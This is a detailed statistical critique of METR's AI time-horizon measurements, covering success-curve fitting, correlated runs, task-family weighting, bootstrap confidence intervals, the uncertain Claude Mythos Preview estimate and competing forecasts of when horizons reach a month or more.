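| Work out a hidden formula | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| Answer a question from local files | HCAST | 0% | 0% |

On the four RE-Bench tasks, the average success rate rose from 25% to 97%. All four count as eight-hour tasks, and few other long tasks constrain Opus 4.6's curve, so these near-perfect results raise its predicted success rate on long tasks. The curve fitted without the public tasks predicts slightly less than 50% success at eight hours.

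In the shared-slope fit, which assumes a single ability, a rise in horizon from $h_1$ to $h_2$ multiplies the odds of success on every task by $(h_2/h_1)^\beta$. METR's January note on the limits of the measure gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the previous suite. At a slope of 0.84, going from there to 12 hours slightly more than doubles the odds. That would raise a 25% success rate to about 42%, but the actual increase was far larger.

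An AI system may have seen the solutions to public tasks during training. METR asked Anthropic, which said that it hadn't trained on any of the suite's public tasks. Anthropic's statement isn't an independent test, and the other public tasks can't settle the matter because Opus 4.5 already did so well on them that Opus 4.6 had little room to improve. But Barry notes that Opus 4.6 is also particularly good at other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve optimising a measurable result. He considers the scores legitimate and suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

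Both explanations are compatible with a second ability. If skill at optimisation is partly separate from other software skills, Opus 4.6's horizon depends on how many optimisation tasks METR happened to include. Earlier results also suggest a separate ability. OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 40% of its RE-Bench runs in 2025, and Opus 4.5 also averages 40% on the five remaining tasks, although its horizon is more than twice that of o3. But five tasks are too few to establish a separate ability, and the 40% drop in horizon is within METR's usual margin of error, a factor of two.

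### Time horizons in other domains

Critics and defenders of the time horizon often conflate three claims about other domains: that horizons there are shorter or longer, that they grow at a different rate, and that the time a task takes humans doesn't predict whether a model succeeds at it. METR's July 2025 study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, provides evidence on all three from nine existing benchmarks, including competition mathematics, science questions, programming and computer use, and from data on Tesla's self-driving software.

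For most benchmarks, METR could find only an overall score for each AI system, which isn't enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope. It therefore assumed a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the average in its own suite, and looked for the horizon $h$ at which the predicted average score equals the actual score $s$:

$$s=\frac1n\sum_t\Big[c_t+(1-c_t)\,\sigma\big(0.6\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big)\Big]$$

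The sum runs over the benchmark's $n$ tasks, and $c_t$ is the chance of guessing a task correctly. When METR applied this shortcut to its own suite, the horizons were usually within 25% of the original ones and always within a factor of two.

The result is much less reliable when a system scores far from 50%. Suppose a benchmark consists of two-minute tasks and a system completes 12% of them. The system's horizon is 12 seconds with the assumed slope of 0.6, but would be just over one second with a slope of 0.3.

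METR found that the leading systems of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in mathematics, science questions and programming. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld and WebArena, where systems operate a computer's graphical interface or websites. In a January note, METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

These gaps show that an agent doesn't have one horizon for all kinds of work, but they are compatible with a single ability. If computer-use tasks are as hard for every agent as programming tasks that take people 50 times longer, we can add a constant to the difficulty of all computer-use tasks and keep one ability per agent. We would need a second ability only if the constant differed between agents. Poor perception is a plausible source of the constant, since the OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures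 it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

### Where human time predicts little

METR could estimate the slope when it had results for single tasks or groups of tasks. It excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the AI systems had a slope below 0.25 per doubling. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28.

Video understanding failed this test, which used video length in place of human time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions labeled with the length of the relevant part of the video. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points each time that length doubled, and the confidence interval for this decline included zero.

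Video length is a poor proxy for how long a task takes people, because they can skip through a video. Similarly, METR reports that o1's success on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, was unrelated to what the jobs paid. Neither result shows that the time people actually need is uninformative.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* comes closer to testing human time itself. Researchers at MIT gave 41 AI systems more than 12,000 written examples of tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the work estimated how long each task takes and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

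By this standard, the systems succeeded 60% of the time. A tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27, which reduces a 60% success rate to about 53%. When the researchers refitted METR's data, the drop in log-odds was 1.08. METR's average for single agents is steeper, at about 2, probably because fitting weak and strong agents together gives a flatter curve than fitting each separately.

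The difference is more likely to come from the form of the tasks than from their subject. The slope for computer and mathematical jobs is 0.29, almost the same as for all jobs together, so the subject doesn't seem to explain it. METR's agents have to carry out many steps that a program then checks, while these systems wrote a single answer of up to 700 words for a person to judge. The researchers suggest that METR's tasks are more deterministic.

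For 11 of the 22 groups of jobs, the slope isn't statistically different from zero. For most of them this is weak evidence of a flat curve, because nine of the 11 estimates are also compatible with the overall slope of 0.27, judging by the standard errors. Legal work, for example, has only 600 ratings. The best evidence for a flat curve comes from healthcare practitioners and technicians, with 5,235 ratings and a slope of 0.06.

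A single scale of difficulty can still be useful when human time fails to predict it, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so even a completely flat curve wouldn't show that agents need several abilities. The comparison between AI systems in the MIT data is more relevant. Newer systems beat older ones by about the same log-odds at every task length, as one ability with a shared slope would predict. But larger systems beat smaller ones by more on short tasks than on long ones, with slopes of 0.32 and 0.23 respectively. The difference in slope is statistically significant but small, and a model with one ability could fit it by using separate slopes for the two groups.

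### Different growth rates

METR found that horizons in mathematics, science questions and programming doubled every two to six months. Horizons in computer use were about two years behind but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months, but this is weak evidence about whether one agent has several abilities, because Tesla's software is a different system from the ones METR tested on mathematics.

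Different doubling times can reflect the same rate of improvement, even for the same agents. If an agent's log-odds of success rise by $g$ per year and fall by $\beta$ with each doubling of task length, its horizon doubles $g/\beta$ times a year. The same improvement therefore increases the horizon more when the success curve is flatter.

The MIT data show how misleading this can be. Their horizon doubles every 2.7 months, much faster than the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. But the slope is only 0.27 per tenfold increase in task length, or 0.08 per doubling, so the log-odds of success rise by about 0.36 a year. In METR's suite, with a slope of 0.6 per doubling and a horizon that doubles every seven months, they rise by about 1 a year. Success therefore improves more slowly on the MIT labour-market tasks, even though their horizon grows faster. For this reason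 the MIT researchers prefer to measure progress by success rates, and they estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

If the same agents gained more log-odds per year in one domain than in another, the order of difficulty between tasks would change over time, which a model with a single ability and a shared slope doesn't allow. The two sets of results differ by a factor of almost three, but they involve different agents, periods and standards of success. METR's study can't settle the question for computer use either, because METR assumed the slope there.

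## Repeated runs and task families

Item response models also assume local independence, so an agent's results should be unrelated once we know its ability and the tasks' difficulties. METR's data violate this assumption because an agent's runs on the same task agree much more often than the fit predicts, and its results on tasks from the same family tend to be correlated. Neither problem necessarily distorts the success curve, but both reduce the evidence behind it.

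### How often all runs agree

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether each agent's runs on each task were unanimous, meaning that all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent and the shared-slope fit gave the right success rates, about 60% of these sets of runs would be unanimous. The actual share is 83%.

Even 60% may seem high for independent runs. An agent with success probability $p$ gets the same result in all $n$ runs with probability

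$$p^n+(1-p)^n$$

The chance that eight independent runs all agree is 0.8% when $p$ is 50%, 43% when it is 90% and 92% when it is 99%. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from tasks that are very easy or very hard for the agent. On tasks close to the horizon, independent runs should nearly always give mixed results, but GPT-5 had mixed results on only a third of these tasks.

The runs are independent in one sense, since nothing carries over from one to the next. If we knew an agent's true success probability on a particular task, its first run would add nothing to our prediction for the second. But the only thing METR's fit uses about the task is its length. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on half of all two-hour tasks and a 5% chance on the other half, so that it succeeds on half of its runs overall. After one success on an unfamiliar two-hour task, the chance of another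 is 91%, because the task is probably one on which the agent has a 95% chance. All eight runs have the same outcome on 66% of these tasks.

### Hard tasks and missing knacks

Repeated runs agree partly because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. A two-hour task that is unusually hard lowers every agent's chances in every run. Runs by the same agent also agree because an agent can be better or worse at a particular task than its general ability would suggest.

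Kwa and colleagues saw both patterns when they gave agents issues from one of METR's own code repositories. All three agents failed nearly every run of the issue that required comments in ten files. On a second issue, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar average scores, 0.35 and 0.45 out of 1. On a third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks in all five runs and GPT-4o got zero in all five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the stronger agent, but a difference in ability that hardly shows on the second issue can't easily explain the complete split on the third.

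These are only a few issues, but the full suite also suggests that both causes matter. After accounting for task length, the average correlation between agents' results is 0.38, because some tasks are hard or easy for most agents. The correlation may be far below 1 partly because individual agents have a knack for particular tasks, although chance differences between runs also lower it.

### Correlated runs in a model

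Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2 handles the two causes separately. Each task has its own difficulty $\theta_i$, which accounts for the tasks that are hard for everyone. The model then lets each agent's success probability on a task deviate from what ability and difficulty imply:

$$p_{ij}\mid\theta_i\;\sim\;\text{Beta}\big(\tilde p_{ij}\,\varphi,\;(1-\tilde p_{ij})\,\varphi\big),\qquad \varphi=\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

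Here $\tilde p_{ij}$ is the probability of success implied by agent $j$'s ability and task $i$'s difficulty, and $p_{ij}$ is the agent's actual probability of success on that task. The model draws $p_{ij}$ once from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, and each of the agent's runs on the task then succeeds with that probability. The number of successes therefore has a beta-binomial distribution.

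The average of $p_{ij}$ is $\tilde p_{ij}$, and its variance is

$$\text{Var}(p_{ij}\mid\theta_i)=\rho\,\tilde p_{ij}\,(1-\tilde p_{ij})$$

The number $\rho$ is also the correlation between two runs of the same agent on the same task. At $\rho=0$ the runs are independent, and as $\rho$ approaches 1 they almost always agree. For a task at the agent's 50% level, $\rho=1/3$ makes every success probability from 0 to 1 equally likely.

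Because several agents try each task, the results can be used to separate a task's difficulty from an agent's knack for it. If agents of similar ability all do badly on a task, the fit raises its difficulty. If some of them succeed on every run and others fail on every run, no single difficulty value can reproduce the results, so $\rho$ has to be larger.

Correlation reduces what repeated runs are worth. The variance of an agent's observed success rate $S$ over $n$ runs is

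$$\text{Var}(S)=\frac{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

which is the variance that $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent runs would have. For eight runs, the effective number is $8/(1+7\rho)$:

| Correlation $\rho$ | All eight runs agree, at a 50% success rate | Effective number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 4.7 |
| 1/3 | 22% | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 62% | 1.4 |

METR's figures for GPT-5 fit the last row best. At a success rate of 50%, a correlation of about 0.7 makes two thirds of six-run sets unanimous, which is what METR found. This correlation includes both causes because it comes from comparing tasks of similar length. In Model 2, the tasks' difficulties account for some of the agreement, so the remaining $\rho$ should be smaller.

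Alexander Barry also tried a beta-binomial curve for METR's research note on its modelling assumptions. He set the variance to $0.1\,p(1-p)$, which means a correlation of 0.1. His version has no separate term for difficulty, so the correlation has to account for both causes, and 0.1 looks much too low for that. It implies that all six runs have the same outcome on only 9% of tasks at the horizon. Barry was exploring a range of plausible fits and didn't spend much time on any one.

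At a correlation of 0.7, even an unlimited number of runs on one task provides only as much information as $1/0.7$, or about 1.4, independent runs. Making six runs per task instead of eight therefore loses little information, reducing the effective number of runs from 1.36 to 1.33. Running an agent once on each of six unrelated tasks would provide 4.5 times as much information as running it six times on one. However, adding tasks can take longer than repeating runs. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs of an evaluation should in theory take about a day, whereas people may have to spend days on a single long task to time it.

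The correlation between runs on the same task doesn't badly affect METR's fit, because extra runs don give a task extra weight. This equal weighting would be exactly right if all runs on a task always agreed. If the runs were independent, a task with eight runs should count four times as much as one with two. At a correlation of 0.7, it should count only 1.15 times as much, which is close to equal weighting. Model 2 automatically adjusts the weights for the correlation.

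The correlation would have a larger effect on a standard error calculated with the usual formula for independent runs. That standard error would be too small by a factor of $\sqrt{1+7\rho}$, or 2.4 when the correlation $\rho$ is 0.7. METR instead calculates its confidence intervals by resampling.

### What a family of 16 tasks is worth

Tasks from the same family provide overlapping information, much as repeated runs of one task do. METR therefore weights each task by $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tasks in its family, as a compromise between counting all tasks equally and counting all families equally.

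The choice affects both the precision of the fit and the quantity it estimates. Suppose the one-hour tasks in a suite consist of one family of 16, on which an agent always fails, and eight families with a single task each, on which it always succeeds:

| | All tasks equal | METR's weights | All families equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each task in the large family | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Total weight of the large family | 16 | 4 | 1 |
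| Weighted success rate on one-hour tasks | 33% | 67% | 89% |

Equal task weights give the success rate for a randomly drawn task, and equal family weights give the rate for a randomly drawn family. The rate under METR's weights has no equally simple interpretation. On these results alone, the agent's 50% horizon would be below one hour with equal task weights and above one hour with the other two schemes.

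We can also ask how similar the tasks would have to be for METR's weights to be right. If any two results from a family have correlation $\kappa$, the family is worth $n/(1+(n-1)\kappa)$ independent tasks, by the same formula as for runs. Setting this equal to $\sqrt{n}$ gives

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}+1}$$

The correlation would have to be 0.2 for a family of 16 and 0.33 for a family of four. There is no obvious reason why tasks in larger families should be less alike, so the square root is best understood as a rule of thumb.

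Barry found that dropping the family weights changes the horizons in METR's data by less than 10%. One likely reason is that the weights act most strongly on the SWAA tasks, which make up 66 of the 228 tasks (29%) but only five of the 79 families (6%). These tasks contain little information about a horizon of several hours. The larger HCAST families also seem to be neither much easier nor much harder than other tasks of their length.

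### A family effect in place of weights

Model 2 replaces the weights with its family deviation $\xi$ and task deviation $\varepsilon$ in difficulty. If their variances are $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$, the difficulties of two equally long tasks from the same family have the correlation

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Sixteen tasks from one family provide little more information about difficulty than one task when nearly all of the variation is between families, but almost as much as 16 unrelated tasks when nearly all of it is within families. The model estimates the between-family and within-family variances from the data, and both can change with task length. If these variances are equal, the average difficulty of 16 tasks from one family is as informative as that of about two unrelated tasks.

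With the family effect included, the horizon averages over variation between families and between tasks within a family, so it describes the agent's performance on a new task from a new family. That is closer to what most readers want to know than the agent's average on the families METR happened to build.

Model 2 still cannot represent an agent that is unusually good at a whole family of tasks, such as one with a good general method for constructing crosswords. Its family effect makes a family harder or easier for all agents alike, and its $\rho$ treats each combination of agent and task separately. The model would therefore treat the agent's unexpected successes on ten crossword tasks as unrelated to each other.

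### The hierarchical bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by asking how much the result would change if the data had turned out differently. Since METR can't build a new suite hundreds of times, it draws new datasets from the one it has. For each agent, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 79 families at random from the 79 in the suite, putting each one back after drawing it. Some families appear two or three times, and on average 29 don't appear at all.
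2. Within each drawn family, draw as many tasks as it contains, again with replacement.
3. For each drawn task, draw as many runs as the agent made on it, with replacement.
4. Recalculate the family weights for the new dataset.
5. Refit the success curve and record the horizon.
6. Repeat the whole procedure many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons.

Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions for their confidence intervals. An early version of METR's code lacked the fourth step. Adding it was one of the code issues they gave to three AI agents, none of which succeeded in five runs.

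The order of the steps matters because a family enters or leaves a dataset as a whole. Some datasets contain the crossword family twice and others omit it, so if an agent is unusually good at crosswords, its estimated horizon varies between datasets. The bootstrap therefore allows for dependence within families without modeling its source, including the agent-specific dependence that Model 2 leaves out. Resampling single runs would give every dataset about the same share of crossword results, and the interval would be much too narrow.

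The third step adds little to the width of METR's intervals. Drawing eight runs from eight identical results always produces the same eight results, so this step changes nothing for the 83% of sets that are unanimous. Most of the width must come from the choice of families and tasks. Nguyen and Fithian similarly treat the 79 families as the units when they calculate confidence intervals for their model comparisons.

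Resampling at all three levels also makes the intervals slightly too wide. Families differ partly because of chance in their tasks and runs, so resampling families reproduces some of that variation, and resampling tasks and runs adds it again.

### What the intervals leave out

METR's intervals measure only how much the horizon depends on the particular families, tasks and runs in the data. This is worth measuring, since Barry considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. But each repetition uses the same logistic curve, so if the curve has the wrong shape, all of the resampled horizons share the error and the interval doesn't get any wider.

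The human times also stay fixed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler let them vary as well, to reflect the small number of human attempts and the use of expert estimates. This widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, partly because METR's own intervals already reflect some of the random error in the human times.

A systematic error matters much more. ErnestScribbler calculated that an error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's intervals often extend by a factor of about two, so such an error could put the true horizon outside them. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons, as expected, by 28 to 47%. The post's author reports that AI wrote practically all of the code for this analysis, so the exact figures deserve an independent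 check.

The bootstrap also can't produce tasks unlike those in the suite. It can show how the horizon would change with a different mix of METR's families, but none of its datasets contains a 100-hour task or a task as messy as writing a research paper.

### Why differences between agents are surer

Kwa and colleagues point out that if METR happens to include many easy tasks of a certain length, the horizons of all agents rise together, so the agents can still be compared with one another. They describe the errors as highly correlated between agents and are more confident in the growth trend than in any single horizon.

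Suppose the errors in two log horizons have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $r$. The error in their difference then has the standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

Suppose one agent has twice the horizon of another, and each agent's interval extends by a factor of two in both directions. These two intervals overlap, and they are the same whether or not the agents' errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the interval for the ratio between the horizons runs from 0.75 to 5.3, so we can't say which agent is better. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the agent with the longer horizon is clearly ahead.

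METR calculates each agent's interval separately, so its chart doesn't show how strongly the agents' errors are correlated. To compare two agents properly, an analyst would draw the same families and tasks for both, refit both curves and record the ratio of the horizons each time.

The correlation is probably strongest between agents with similar horizons, because the same tasks determine both horizons. GPT-4's horizon depends mainly on tasks of a few minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's on tasks of many hours, so an unlucky choice of long tasks affects only Opus 4.6's. Agents' knacks for particular tasks also weaken the correlation. For example, the large drop in Opus 4.6's horizon without the public tasks was mostly specific to that model.

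### Claude Mythos Preview, at the edge of the suite

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and METR now warns on its web page of estimates that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

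The interval extends further upwards than downwards, even on a log scale. Its lower limit is 16 hours divided by 1.9, and its upper limit is 16 hours multiplied by 3.4. If the true horizon were six hours, the agent should fail most of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR would see those failures. If the true horizon were either 100 or 200 hours, the agent should complete most of those tasks, and the suite lacks the longer tasks needed to distinguish between the two horizons.

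A rough calculation shows how much the estimated horizon can depend on a single task. If the five longest tasks each took 16 hours and were the only evidence, then at a slope of 0.6, the value for Opus 4.6, success on two of them would imply a horizon of about 8 hours. Success on three would imply 31 hours, and success on four 161 hours. The real fit is more stable because it also uses the shorter tasks.

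Resampling exposes this weakness. Suppose Mythos Preview completes three of the five tasks and always fails the other two, and each task is in its own family. Then 13% of the bootstrap datasets contain neither failed task. In those datasets the agent has a perfect record at 16 hours and above, so the fitted curve tends to stay high through the longest tasks and cross 50% at some length beyond them. The crossing point depends on the slope, which now comes entirely from failures on shorter tasks.

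If a dataset contains only a few failures, spread over short and long tasks alike, the fitted slope is close to zero and the horizon can be absurdly long. With a 95% success rate on 16-hour tasks and a slope of 0.3, for example, METR's formula gives about 290,000 hours. With no failures, there is no best estimate, because a longer horizon always fits slightly better. The interval leaves out the highest 2.5% of the resampled horizons, so such results determine its upper limit only when they are more common than that. The 55 hours are an extrapolation of the logistic curve to almost twice the length of the longest task.

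The bootstrap has the opposite problem when an agent completes all of the longest tasks. Every resampled dataset then shows perfect results at that length, as if the agent could not fail. But an agent with a true success rate of 55% on such tasks would complete five out of five unrelated ones 5% of the time.

METR says "at least 16 hours" because it doesn't trust its suite to measure horizons beyond that point. The figure isn't a statistical lower limit, since the interval extends down to 8.5 hours. The 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 lies well inside the interval, but this overlap doesn't show that the two agents are equally capable. Comparing their results on the same long tasks would be a better test.

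In November 2026, METR published a new round of evaluations, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The updated chart includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks can reduce the uncertainty above 16 hours, provided strong agents fail some of them. But their lengths are estimates, and a bootstrap that treats human times as fixed would leave out the errors in those estimates.

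## Estimating horizons and their trend together

METR's best-known figure, the rate at which horizons double, comes from a second regression. Kwa and colleagues first estimated a horizon for each agent, then took the 12 agents that were at the frontier on release and fitted a straight line:

$$\log_2 h_j = a + b\,d_j + e_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the 50% horizon of agent $j$, $d_j$ is the date its developer first announced it, and $e_j$ is its distance from the line. Ordinary least squares sets $a$ and $b$ to minimize the sum of the squared distances. A straight line on a log scale means exponential growth, with horizons doubling every $1/b$ days. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240), so horizons more than triple each year. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days.

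### Where the line starts

The doubling time depends heavily on which agents the line goes through. METR recalculated it when it released Time Horizon 1.1:

| Agents since | Doubling time, 2025 suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | 167-hour horizon at the second rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | September 2027 |
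| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

The last column shows when horizons would reach a working month if they kept doubling at the rate in the third column. The projection starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and had a horizon of 320 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1. These calculations predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered the most recent horizons and would make growth slightly slower.

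METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so the series since 2019 uses their horizons from the old suite. Growth since 2023 is faster on the new suite because it lowered the estimated horizons of both versions of GPT-4 and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

The start date makes a larger difference than the suite. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that OpenAI's o3 lay well above their long-run trend line (p = 0.006), but they had only seven frontier agents from 2024 and 2025 and put little confidence in a separate trend for those years.

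Kwa and colleagues also tried other shapes for the trend. Horizons that grow by a fixed number of minutes per year fit badly, and so does a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential has an $R^2$ of at least 0.96. They expected curves with more parameters to overfit the data from 12 agents.

METR also rejects a logistic trend, in which growth eventually levels off, as a poor fit because horizons show no sign of slowing. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because the early part of a logistic curve looks almost exactly like an exponential and can fit past horizons just as well. METR's better argument is that small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings, so the fitted ceiling would be unreliable.

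### What the second regression doesn't know

METR reduces each agent's hundreds of runs to a single horizon before it fits the trend. Some of these horizons are much less certain than others. On the 2025 suite, the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, a factor of 11.5, while the interval for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 ran from 4 to 16 minutes, a factor of four. Weighting each agent by the precision of its horizon would give GPT-4 about three times as much influence as Opus 4.5, but ordinary least squares ignores the uncertainty and weights them equally. Kwa and colleagues tried weighted least squares and found that it hardly changed the trend, but they did so before METR had agents with horizons as close to the length of the suite's longest tasks as Opus 4.5's.

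The regression also ignores the errors that agents share because they attempt the same tasks. The formula for the slope shows which of these errors matter:

$$b=\frac{\sum_j (d_j-\bar d)\,\log_2 h_j}{\sum_j (d_j-\bar d)^2}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average release date. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out, because the distances $d_j-\bar d$ add up to zero. If only the long tasks are too easy, only recent horizons rise, and the line tilts. Suppose 12 agents came out at even intervals over six years, and the last three have horizons twice as long as they should be. A measured doubling time of 207 days should then be about 229.

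The usual standard error for $b$ would be wrong here because it assumes that the errors are unrelated. Kwa and colleagues instead take their interval of 166 to 240 days from the hierarchical bootstrap, which recalculates the trend from resampled data. This captures shared errors only if each repetition uses the same families and tasks for all agents. METR's research note describes resampling separately for each agent to calculate the intervals for single horizons. If METR did the same for the trend, an error that shifts all horizons equally would make the doubling time look less certain than it is. Separate resampling would also partly average out an error common to the recent agents, although such an error wouldn't average out in reality.

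This bootstrap also leaves the list of agents unchanged. Kwa and colleagues resampled the agents in a separate sensitivity analysis of when horizons will reach one month. They acknowledge that estimating in several stages loses information, and suggest that estimating the trend directly from the raw data could make better use of the data.

### Tasks, agents and progress in one model

Moss built such a model in February 2026 and described it in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Moss revised the post after comments from METR's Thomas Kwa, adding OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to the main analysis, which uses only Time Horizon 1.1. Two new appendices cover all the agents METR had tested on either suite and compare the success curves behind two definitions of the 80% horizon.

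The model has three parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
p_{ij} &= \sigma\big(\beta_i(\theta_j-b_i)\big)\\
b_i &= a+k\log t_i+u_i\\
\theta_j &= g(d_j)+v_j
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the two-parameter model, with a slope $\beta_i$ for each task. In the second line, the difficulty $b_i$ of a task rises with the logarithm of its human time $t_i$, and $u_i$ is how much harder or easier the task is than the average task of the same length. In the third line, an agent's ability $\theta_j$ follows a trend $g$ over release dates, and $v_j$ is how far the agent is above or below the trend. An agent's 50% horizon $h_j$ is the human time at which average task difficulty equals the agent's ability, so $\log h_j=(\theta_j-a)/k$.

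Moss estimates all the unknowns at once with Bayesian methods. Each unknown starts with a prior, which is a range of plausible values, and the data narrow it to a posterior. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior. An agent with ambiguous results has a wide posterior for its ability, so it automatically has less influence on the trend.

Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2 also estimates difficulties but, unlike Moss's model, doesn't use release dates in the fit. Nguyen and Fithian therefore observe the growth over time in the horizons after estimating them, whereas Moss assumes a trend and estimates its parameters.

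With a straight line for $g$, Moss finds a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. METR's two-stage method gives 131 days for agents since 2023, which is also 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.5 to 5.3. The more elaborate model gives nearly the same estimate, with an interval about a fifth narrower.

Some of that extra precision may be false. Moss warns that the intervals are too narrow because the model treats human times as exact. As described in the post, the model also has no term for task families, which METR's bootstrap accounts for.

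In an informal analysis posted as a comment, Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, later extended Moss's model to allow for errors in the human times. Korenblit found that a Student-t distribution, which allows for more extreme errors, fitted the recorded times best, followed by a log-normal distribution and then the Weibull distribution Moss had suggested. Assuming larger errors in the expert estimates changed the results little.

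### Four trends and their forecasts

Moss fitted four models of how ability grows. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, and a quadratic adds a term for acceleration. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating S-shaped curve levels off at a ceiling.

To compare them, Moss estimated how well each model predicts single results that are left out of the fit, and added up the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. The totals differ by at most about six points, and by about three when the data include the older agents. The average squared errors are almost identical. The forecasts for 50% horizons, however, are far apart:

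| Trend in ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

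AI Futures, a forecasting group, suggested the 125-year horizon as a possible threshold for an AI system that can take over programming. Going from a one-month horizon to a 125-year horizon requires about 10.6 doublings. This takes 46 months on the linear trend, in line with a doubling every 4.3 months, and 25 months on the quadratic trend, averaging less than two and a half months per doubling.

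Moss's month seems to be a calendar month of about 720 hours rather than METR's 167 working hours. Counting back from September 2028 with a doubling every 4.3 months gives a November 2025 horizon of three hours with a 720-hour month, but only about 40 minutes with a 167-hour month. METR estimated a horizon of more than five hours for Opus 4.5, which was released that November. With METR's 167-hour month, the linear forecast would move about nine months earlier, to the end of 2027.

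The near-tie between the four scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison hardly tests the trend. If the analyst leaves out one agent's results on one task, its results on more than 200 other tasks still determine its ability almost completely, whatever the shape of $g$. A trend that was badly wrong about future agents could therefore score nearly as well as a correct one.

A more informative test would leave out the newest agents and predict them from the older ones. Claude Mythos Preview allows a rough version of this test, since Moss's data end with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The linear trend implies a horizon of just under seven hours in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. METR's estimate was "at least 16 hours", with an interval starting at 8.5 hours. Barry adds that METR tested an early version that seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic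 announced.

That looks like acceleration, but Opus 4.5's horizon was already almost twice what the linear trend implies for its release date. Mythos Preview's horizon is about 2.4 times what the trend implies, and it lies at the edge of what the suite can measure. One estimate this uncertain isn't enough to distinguish a straight line from a gentle upward curve.

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The posterior for that date was nearly the same as the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. METR thinks there is a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, because a system that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. But this argument doesn't establish when that will happen. METR says that in AI Futures' forecasting model, changing one parameter, which controls how quickly growth accelerates,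 can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

The data are better evidence about the past than about a future ceiling. In Moss's power-law fit, they don't support a slowdown over the period covered. The saturating curve's good score is consistent with this, because that curve can start to level off after the last agent in the data.

### A bend in early 2024

When Moss added the agents that METR had tested only on the old suite, the trend bent visibly at about the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the four smooth curves fit it well. Kwa had expected a straight line and a power law with slight acceleration to fit best over the whole period since GPT-2.

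Korenblit fitted two straight segments to capture the bend. They meet in early 2024, and the second is nearly eight times as steep as the first. When Korenblit combined this model with the linear one to get the best predictions, the two-segment model received 64% of the weight, which Korenblit calls "a lean, not a clear win".

The early segment may be weak evidence about progress in general. Time Horizon 1.1 includes only two agents from before 2024, both versions of GPT-4, with horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. They came out eight months apart, so a line through the two points is almost flat. This flat stretch also explains why METR's doubling time falls from 131 to 89 days when the series starts in 2024 instead of 2023.

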